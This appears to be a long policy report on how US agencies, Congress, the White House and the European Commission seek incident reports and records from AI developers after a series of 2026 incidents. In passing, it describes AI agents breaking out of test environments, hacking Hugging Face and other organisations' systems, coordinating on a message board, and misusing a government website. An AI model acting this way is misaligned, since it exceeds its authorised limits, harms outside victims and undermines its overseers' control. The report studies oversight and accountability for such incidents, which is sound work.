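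American officials have been less open about some of their findings. On 11 June Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". When IBTimes UK published *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no agency had publicly confirmed this or named the systems. The NSA has good reasons not to publish weaknesses in classified networks, but Congress and the public then have to rely on one senator's account of a conversation and can't easily tell whether the claim is exaggerated.

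### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a compulsory alternative on 10 November. Their American AI Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for the models it covers, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. MeriTalk describes the process:

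1. Before it first releases a covered model, or deploys one after substantial changes, the developer gives the NSA access to the model. It also hands over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.
2. The reviewers look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone to make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
3. They have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30.
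4. The developer can generally deploy the model only if it carries out the NSA's recommendations.
5. If the government does not complete the review in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

The fourth step would give the NSA something close to a licensing power, but the fifth would prevent it from blocking a model by not acting. US merger law is similar. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, and can then proceed if officials have not acted. But merger officials can demand more documents, which stops the clock until the companies have substantially complied. If the AI bill's extension is a fixed 30 days, a developer could hand over important records late and let the time run out. The Commerce Department could prevent this by starting the clock only when a submission is complete.

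Sixty days is also a long time in this industry. OpenAI launched Astra in September and another model in November, so a full review of either would have taken up most of the time between the two launches.

A similar Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have created a federal office to evaluate models for national security risks and prohibited the deployment of risky ones (AGORA database, 2024). It lapsed. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill will also lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

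### Incidents before release

The American AI Security Act would lead to less disclosure of incidents than its broad access provisions suggest. The NSA's review would begin when a developer wanted to release a model, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. The NSA would not have reviewed it if OpenAI had never planned to release it. Even with a release planned for the autumn, the NSA might have received the model months after OpenAI's staff first saw agents using the message board in May.

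Reviewers might also learn from a capability test that a model can break into a server, but not that it had already broken into one during training. The developer's information about training and safety tests could fill that gap, but only if the regulations required a list of control incidents and near-misses. The NSA would then need to check the list against the logs, since a developer could leave out an incident by mistake or classify it as something else.

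Lawmakers could extend agencies' access to include models that companies use only internally. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in July, would move toward this by letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But officials could use that power only if they knew about the danger. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers unreleased agents but is voluntary.

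### Staff, clearances and secrets

Agencies would need many more specialists to use this access regularly. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency for the 2027 fiscal year, $77 million more than the year before, including over $60 million to hire people for critical positions. They set aside at least $5 million (about 0.2% of the total) for AI-enabled security testing. That money would help civilian agencies secure their own AI systems and defend against attackers who use AI, but it would not fund a team to inspect the logs of developers such as OpenAI.

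The NSA has more technical staff and is used to handling secrets, which partly explains why Gottheimer and Lawler chose it. It also breaks into foreign networks and could use a powerful hacking model to do so. It might therefore want to keep a newly discovered technique secret, while the software's maker and users would want to know about it immediately. CAISI has no intelligence mission, so it would have fewer such conflicts, but it depends on other agencies for much of the classified expertise.

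Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace government reviewers, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Under a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, whose text Representative Trahan's office has published, licensed private organisations would assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. Gottheimer's objection is strongest for weapons, where a tester may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. It is much weaker for control incidents, since METR's staff reconstructed the agents' behaviour in July mainly from OpenAI's own transcripts.

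Companies worry about what happens to material they hand over. Logs can contain customers' data, working passwords and details of how a model was built. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and public-records law lets agencies withhold confidential business information. Neither law protects the material from a hacker who breaks into the agency. Inspecting records on the developer's premises would reduce that risk, but the developer could then see what investigators were looking for.

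Agencies would also need AI tools to read so many records. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model for its forensic work in July because American frontier models refused too many necessary requests, according to the copy of the senators' August letter on Senator Schiff's website. METR used an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. A federal investigator would want a model that answers questions about hacking and has no connection to the incident.

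### Voluntary or compulsory access

The main argument for voluntary access is that it can start immediately and be quite extensive. CAISI and the UK institute began testing models without waiting for legislation, and developers gave the UK institute versions with some guardrails removed. Under a compulsory system, a company's lawyers might limit every submission to what the regulations required. Trust also makes it easier for engineers to discuss a problem informally before they fully understand it.

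Supporters of voluntary review also fear that approval before release would become a form of licensing, with a short-staffed agency delaying useful models. CBS News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with lawmakers* (2026) reports that Altman lobbied members of both parties in June against proposals to require government approval. The shutdown of Anthropic's models that month gave this fear some support, because a decision based on an undisclosed concern disrupted customers around the world.

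The case against voluntary access is that a developer with something to hide can decline, or can offer a finished model and withhold the records of what went wrong during training. The incidents that would embarrass a company most are the hardest to get access to. The secrecy of the June framework makes this worse, since outsiders cannot see which companies took part or what they agreed to show. In the August letter, quoted by Senator Warner's office (2026), the senators warned that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge" and asked for a system based on statute. Supporters of the executive order also had doubts. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Republican and a Democratic lawmaker called the 30-day review an important step but noted that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

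Reuters reported that by September OpenAI wanted Congress to mandate testing standards and independent assessments. This is compatible with Altman's position in June, because a law can require tests without letting officials veto a release. Congress could likewise give an agency the right to inspect the logs of any control incident, including one that involved an unreleased model, and leave release decisions to the company. Such a law would avoid most of the objections about delay and would do more to uncover past incidents than a 30-day test of a finished product.

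By November, Van Hollen had moved from making requests to calling for legislation. In a video reported in CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*, he said Congress needed a "day-one plan" for AI safety and that companies should be liable for harm, including when a model gets onto the internet by itself. He was also challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, who will control the chamber's agenda from January. Gottheimer listed accountability for rogue agents among possible subjects for the new Congress, along with critical infrastructure, child protection, jobs and chips.

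## The White House reporting order and the federal reporting channel

While members of Congress were writing bills, the White House went in ten days from asking AI companies to police themselves to telling them they had to report incidents. It did so without a new law, and it does not appear to have published reporting instructions by early December.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

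The companies agreed to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

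None of the four layers involves telling the government, an affected organisation or the public about an incident. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text, including a commitment to processes that ensure "any issues are promptly identified and resolved". A company could honour that commitment by finding that an agent had escaped, fixing the cause and telling only its own directors.

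The accord could still help investigators indirectly, because a regulator or congressional committee could later demand the auditors' findings and reports to the board. How useful these records are will depend on the auditors. The government does not appoint them, and the accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A developer may therefore be able to negotiate the scope of an audit, as OpenAI did with METR.

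Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. But a law containing only those steps would not require developers to report incidents to the government.

### The statement of 9 October

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that coordinates federal policy on AI. It answers to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs:

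- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service
- Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC.

The Force's first public action concerned Anthropic. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications, and the next day it published a report on several incidents. The Force then gave a statement to Axios, and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported it as an exclusive.

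In the statement, the Force told all AI companies to disclose security incidents immediately and repair the harm. It described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

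They also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, Clayton asked Anthropic to be fully open with the affected parties and the public and to make amends to those it had harmed.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. However, Anthropic had already told the State Department about the visa forms when the Force issued the statement. Officials were reacting to a voluntary disclosure, so the case is not evidence that their demand could reveal a hidden incident.

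### The legal basis

Some press accounts called the statement mandatory, while others stressed that it had no penalties. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) uses "mandates" in its headline but ends by noting that the Force specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Both descriptions are fair, because the Force demanded reports but did not explain what would happen to a company that refused.

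The reporting order does not appear to have cited a statute either. A president cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills and held that such an order needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Force is a coordinating body, so it would have to rely on the powers of the agencies whose officials sit on it. Those agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they can impose a general duty on companies.

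Several existing laws come close to supporting the demand, but each has a gap:

- **The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022** will require organisations in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The White House was still reviewing CISA's final rule on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, so the duty had not taken effect. The law is also mainly about attacks on an organisation's own systems, rather than what its AI agents do to others.
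- **The Defense Production Act**, the basis of President Biden's revoked reporting order, lets a president collect information from industry. Trump does not appear to have invoked it for incident reports.
- **Export control law** lets officials restrict foreign access to a model. They could use it to put pressure on a company, but it does not contain a general duty to report an agent's misbehaviour.
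- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent if the agent acted without instructions, and the act does not require anyone to report a break-in.

The administration's conduct in the following week also suggests that the statement was not a legal requirement. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account that Stan cites. A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA described reports of control incidents as voluntary. On 17 October, Clayton himself described mandatory reporting as something the Force was still considering, MeriTalk reported.

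The statement was therefore probably a political demand. A company that ignored it could anger the administration but would not break any law that the Force had identified.

The word "immediately" was also open to interpretation. The Force did not say when the time for reporting began, or whether the nine days Anthropic took to notify the Philadelphia police were too long.

### The channel under construction

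Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work. The window closes on 12 February 2027. Wiles can extend the Force's mandate or give its tasks to another body, according to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*.

Michael is responsible for building the reporting system, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems at AI developers. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a separate group on the White House accord. The Force also asked the President's science advisers for a report on the risks of AI, including "model control and accountability".

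Kupor wanted the government to have more than companies' own reports. According to MeriTalk, he suggested in a television interview on 12 October that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action. That would connect the accord's auditors to the government, which the accord itself does not do. Verifying compliance would also need a legal basis, unless companies consented.

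On 12 November Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to an administration spokesperson cited by CNA. The members also discussed how critical infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The published account did not include a draft, a deadline for reports or a list of reportable incidents, so progress has been hard to judge from outside.

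After company representatives met officials in early December, the White House announced that the companies would set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors under the accord by the end of 2026, iDNES.cz reports. They also wanted meetings for the independent oversight required by the accord's fourth layer to begin by 31 January 2027. Companies did not yet have a public date for using the reporting channel.

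Michael's most basic decision is who should receive a report. A developer whose agent misuses a government website might now contact the affected agency, CISA, the FBI, CAISI (which the administration has renamed CAISSI), the NSA or the Force. Each has a reason to want the information, but a company could tell one and leave the others unaware. Michael works at the Pentagon, and a reporting system based there would also need a quick way to warn civilian victims such as the Philadelphia police.

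CISA already has a portal for incident reports, and it expanded the form on 9 November. The new form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider threat. These questions suit an organisation describing an attack on itself, but they would be awkward to apply to the visa forms incident, because Anthropic's model used a public website without hacking it.

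Private organisations can use the portal voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect their submissions from public disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The State Department may therefore have to report an AI agent's attack on its systems, while the agent's developer does not.

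Participants in NIST's May workshop recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, ExecutiveGov reported in November. A common format would let officials compare incidents across developers, which is very hard to do while each company decides what to include.

### What the October guidance asks developers to keep and report

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October contains the most detailed federal advice on reporting so far. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented it as progress on a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The guidance was therefore not simply a response to the Force's statement a week earlier.

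The advice starts with evidence, since a developer cannot report what it has not recorded. The National Law Review lists the material that developers should preserve as far as an investigation requires:

- the model's weights, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training
- the environment in which the agent was working
- logs of activity in the sandbox and on the network
- actions and requests to use tools that the system rejected.

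The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct each agent's actions and written reasoning. Records of rejected actions are especially useful for near-misses. If a network block stops an agent from reaching an outside server, the rejected request may be the only evidence that it tried.

The agencies also advise developers to have humans verify key facts and to cross-check them with models from a different family. That advice addresses METR's doubts about using an OpenAI model to analyse the Hugging Face attack.

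After an incident, the agencies recommend that a developer report it in four ways:

1. It notifies every party whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even those that were not the agent's final target, and shares timelines and transcripts with their incident responders.
2. It meets all its legal duties to report, including any duty to inform CISA or law enforcement.
3. It then voluntarily tells CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about the control incident or near-miss. This report should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not just on which systems it compromised.
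4. It shares details with the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The advice to notify every affected party would apply to "Organization 1", the unnamed company whose platform OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face attack. Transcripts from OpenAI could have shown the company what the agents were doing with the account.

Voluntary reports to CAISI and the NSA could have given the government two weeks' warning of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board on 27 June, and it would probably have counted as at least a near-miss. But OpenAI would have reported it only if someone there had recognised its importance.

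The advice sets no fixed deadline for public disclosure and is not itself legally binding, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for deciding whether a company acted reasonably. If they are right, a developer that destroyed its logs or failed to warn a victim could find it harder to defend itself in a lawsuit.

The same lawyers note that the guidance does not address attorney-client privilege, and they recommend having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. A company that followed both pieces of advice would keep thorough records but could still claim privilege over its analysis of them.

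### Enforcement without a statute

Federal contracts are probably the strongest tool the administration already has. Many Pentagon contracts require suppliers to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Officials could write similar terms for AI incidents. A supplier that broke them could lose the contract, and one that knowingly hid a serious breach while claiming payment might owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

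Participants in NIST's workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices. Michael's Pentagon job puts him in a good position to pursue them. A pending Senate bill would require large Pentagon AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

Such clauses would apply only to companies that want government business. They would also have to cover unreleased models, because a clause limited to the product the government buys would miss an incident in a separate training run. But a very broad clause could be challenged in court. Federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's vaccination requirement for contractors' employees because they thought it exceeded his authority over procurement. A duty to report incidents involving a supplier's AI models is more closely connected to what the government is buying, but the connection is weaker for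 an experimental model that no agency uses.

Prosecutors can investigate a suspected crime and demand records without waiting for Michael's protocols. They are more likely to do so after a visible break-in than after an incident known only to the developer. The law on false statements also covers voluntary reports to agencies such as CAISI, so a developer can be prosecuted for lying in one.

Political pressure may have the quickest effect. Large developers depend on the government for permits, contracts and favourable policy, and in June they saw how suddenly officials could intervene. The export controls on Anthropic's models also restricted access for South Korea's government and for companies in a joint cybersecurity project, according to the OECD summary *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). The Force has not publicly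 threatened similar measures against companies that fail to report, but executives might still prefer an embarrassing disclosure to the risk of provoking it.

However, political pressure can be uneven. Officials could be lenient with a company they like and severe with one they distrust, and without published criteria outsiders could not easily tell if this was happening. The pressure also has less effect on foreign developers such as Moonshot AI, and it could disappear if Trump lost interest or Wiles let the Force's mandate expire.

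Companies may also hesitate to report because Ferguson, a vice chair of the Force, heads the FTC, which was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives the Force access to an official with enforcement powers, but a developer may worry that reporting to the Force means giving evidence to its regulator. The Force could promise to keep reports from the FTC's investigators, but that promise would be much less secure than a safe harbour, which legally limits how the government may use a company's report.

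## Demands for information by the FTC, the Justice Department and the European Commission

Five days after the White House told AI companies to report incidents, the FTC ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their own incidents. The FTC already had the power to demand records from companies it was investigating, so it did not need a new reporting system. The Justice Department and the European Commission can also compel developers to answer. Any of the three could obtain the internal records that OpenAI withheld from House members, but they do not release most of what they collect.

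### The FTC's two tools

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand when it suspects a violation of a law it enforces, such as the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It must describe the conduct under investigation and name the law that may apply.

An FTC commissioner must sign each demand, and the FTC must already have approved the subject in a resolution. In November 2023 the FTC adopted a ten-year resolution for investigations of AI products and services, so its staff can probably send demands to developers without a new vote.

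The FTC can demand information from a company without proof of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. The inquiry must fall within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

A company that objects to a demand has several chances to resist:

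1. Its lawyers meet FTC staff, normally within 14 days, and try to narrow the request.
2. If they fail, the company can petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. These petitions are generally public.
3. The Commission has 40 days to rule.
4. If the company still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal judge to order it to comply. The company risks contempt of court only if it defies the judge.

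Judges usually enforce these demands, but in August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because it was probably retaliation for the group's criticism of the social network X. The FTC appealed.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to file a special report, even if it does not suspect any of them of breaking the law. On 28 October 2026, the FTC used this power to ask nine companies how they use personal data to set prices and pay. They had 45 days to answer and could petition to limit or quash the orders, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. A company that ignores an order can owe a few hundred dollars a day after a formal notice of default, and the FTC can also go to court. The FTC cannot use section 6(b) to question executives in person.

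The main advantage of a 6(b) order is that every company gets the same questions. The FTC could ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI how many times their internal models exceeded authorised limits in the past year. Representative Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic that question in August, and neither gave him a number. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have issued such an order.

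### What stays confidential

The FTC Act generally prohibits the agency from publishing material it has compelled a company to produce in an investigation, unless the company consents. The material is also exempt from public-records requests, and FTC lawyers take testimony in private. The agency can use the evidence in a lawsuit and share it with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential.

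These rules restrict the FTC, but the company can talk about the investigation. Anthropic described the FTC's demand in the prospectus for its share offering, as Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*. The prospectus also described four models that had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One used a stored password to take administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed, but they closely resemble the break-ins that Anthropic announced in July, so the prospectus may mostly have added detail. Because Anthropic published the prospectus to sell shares, investors learned more from the company than the FTC was free to tell them.

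Congress has better access than the public to information the FTC collects. The FTC Act lets the agency give confidential material to a congressional committee or subcommittee. The agency must notify the company, but the company cannot veto the transfer. Individual members do not have this access, so Casar could not have obtained OpenAI's answers by writing to the FTC on his own.

Committee chairs who take over in January could therefore ask the FTC for a developer's documents instead of subpoenaing the developer. That might avoid a long court fight like the Senate's with Backpage. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, could object that the transfer would harm an open investigation, and a committee might then have to subpoena the agency.

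### Earlier demands to AI companies

In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand to find out whether the company had harmed consumers through poor data security or through ChatGPT's false statements about real people. One set of questions concerned a bug that had let some users see other people's chat titles and some payment information.

The public knows this because the Washington Post published the 20-page demand in July 2023. OpenAI's answers remained secret, and the FTC does not appear to have announced an outcome. Three years later, outsiders cannot tell how much the FTC's staff learned about OpenAI's handling of that incident.

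The FTC's studies under section 6(b) have been more open. In January 2024 the FTC ordered OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to explain their investments and partnerships within 45 days. Its staff published a report on the deals almost a year later.

In September 2025 the FTC sent orders about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It published their names and a copy of the questions, which covered how the companies tested for harm to children, monitored for it after release and enforced age limits. The companies' answers are confidential, and the FTC does not appear to have published a report on them by early December 2026. Reports from such studies may also arrive too late to help anyone respond to a particular incident.

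### The investigation of 2026

The FTC opened its investigation of AI safety in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, after the New York Post reported it, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters the investigation was industry-wide and included OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The FTC has not published a full list of the companies involved.

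METR is probably a source of evidence rather than the target of an investigation. The FTC has limited authority to sue nonprofits such as METR, but it can demand records from almost anyone. Those records could include METR's private report to OpenAI, which contains the excerpts that OpenAI kept out of the public version.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Her source said the agency would send demands to other organisations later.

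On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that, according to a spokesperson, individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the spokesperson did not name them. She wrote that the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. But OpenAI had received the same kind of document demand, and its executives may also have received demands for testimony that the FTC did not confirm.

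OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively. Infobae reported that, as of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no dates for the testimony. There appears to have been no public complaint, settlement or finding by early December.

### Safety claims as a legal theory

The FTC has no general authority over AI safety, so it has to connect an incident to consumers. For example, Merken and Scarcella explain that a company may have deceived consumers if it concealed known dangers or made claims about safeguards that proved inaccurate.

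The FTC's request for marketing materials fits that theory. Its staff could compare a company's public statement that a model was safe with the incident records it held at the time. They would need to prove only that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, not that an agent had injured a customer. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about ChatGPT's safety.

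The FTC could also argue that a company's weak controls are unfair to consumers even if the company made no false promise. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used this argument against companies that failed to secure customers' data. The FTC would need to show that the weak controls caused or were likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits did not outweigh it. This could be hard to show when an unreleased model has sent incomplete visa forms to a government department.

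The deception theory is hard to apply to a developer that says little about safety, because the FTC has little to disprove. Statements such as "safety is a priority" are probably too vague to count as deceptive. If the FTC punishes only specific claims, company lawyers may advise making fewer of them, and the public could get less information.

Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the agents had followed instructions rather than acted on their own, according to Infobae. The News International reports that he thinks developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests result in hacks.

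Ferguson's description makes it easier to hold a developer responsible, because the company set the task. But nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Under the federal guidance of October, only uninstructed actions count as control incidents, so a developer that accepted Ferguson's view could argue that the year's most serious break-in was not one.

If the FTC finds a violation, a settlement may be the most useful result for disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company violates it. In data security cases, such orders have often required companies to report later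 breaches to the FTC. A similar order could require OpenAI or Anthropic to report control incidents without any new law, but it would bind only the company that signed it.

### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, and the Justice Department announced it on 5 November. It took over an AI task force that dated from January and brings together the FBI and several of the department's divisions, including criminal, civil, antitrust and national security, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

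The task force coordinates cases that other parts of the department investigate. It sorts out overlapping inquiries, recommends priorities and serves as the main contact for the White House's Super Intelligence Force. It will also write guidance on prosecuting crimes involving AI and on judging companies' compliance measures. The memorandum does not appear to give investigators new power to compel evidence.

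If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect these notices to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memorandum, notification should not cause delay, and prosecutors can skip it when they face an imminent threat to public safety or might lose evidence.

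The memorandum stresses misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, and it treats American AI technology as something to protect. Developers whose agents escape do not seem to be the main target, but the memorandum also covers companies engaged in "fraud or other unlawful conduct". Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, said the department planned to strengthen routine reporting on the technology's risks and press companies to maintain safeguards on their systems' behavior.

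A criminal investigation can obtain some evidence that the FTC cannot. Prosecutors can use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret, to subpoena documents and testimony on fairly slight suspicion. If they show probable cause, a judge can issue a search warrant, which lets agents arrive without warning and copy the company's servers. Under an FTC demand, the company's own staff collect the files, and their selection can be incomplete. In METR's investigation, the transcripts that OpenAI first selected covered only part of the attack.

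Prosecutors can also charge individuals and offer leniency to employees who cooperate. An engineer who saw an early warning might then have a strong reason to say who decided to ignore it.

Prosecutors would have difficulty finding a crime that fits when nobody told the agent to break in. Merken and Scarcella report that they could use existing fraud, securities and hacking laws by arguing that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system's misconduct. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, but the Justice Department does not appear to have publicly confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

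Criminal investigations are the most secretive. Federal rules prohibit prosecutors and grand jurors from disclosing grand jury proceedings, with no general exception for congressional oversight. Witnesses can usually talk about their own testimony, but if prosecutors decide not to bring charges, the public and Congress may never learn what the investigation found.

### The European Commission's powers

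The European Union's AI Act gives it powers specifically over AI developers. The Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

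Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer has to provide access to the model, which can include its source code.

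Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer for breaking the act's main rules, giving incomplete or misleading answers, or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

The Commission had much less leverage before August. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Now that Article 92 is in force, the Commission can insist on access, but it does not appear to have announced an evaluation of either company's models.

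### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the office and 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of the Commission's requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says the Commission is reviewing safety answers from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, but this probably mixes up the two groups of companies.

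Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, although it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Mondaq applies that distinction to requests about certain AI systems, but describes requests to developers of general-purpose models as binding. Article 101 supports that description, since it allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

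The Commission did not initially name the recipients. In October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins, and that the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is unclear whether Virkkunen meant the August requests, but she described the same subjects: security, external evaluation and monitoring.

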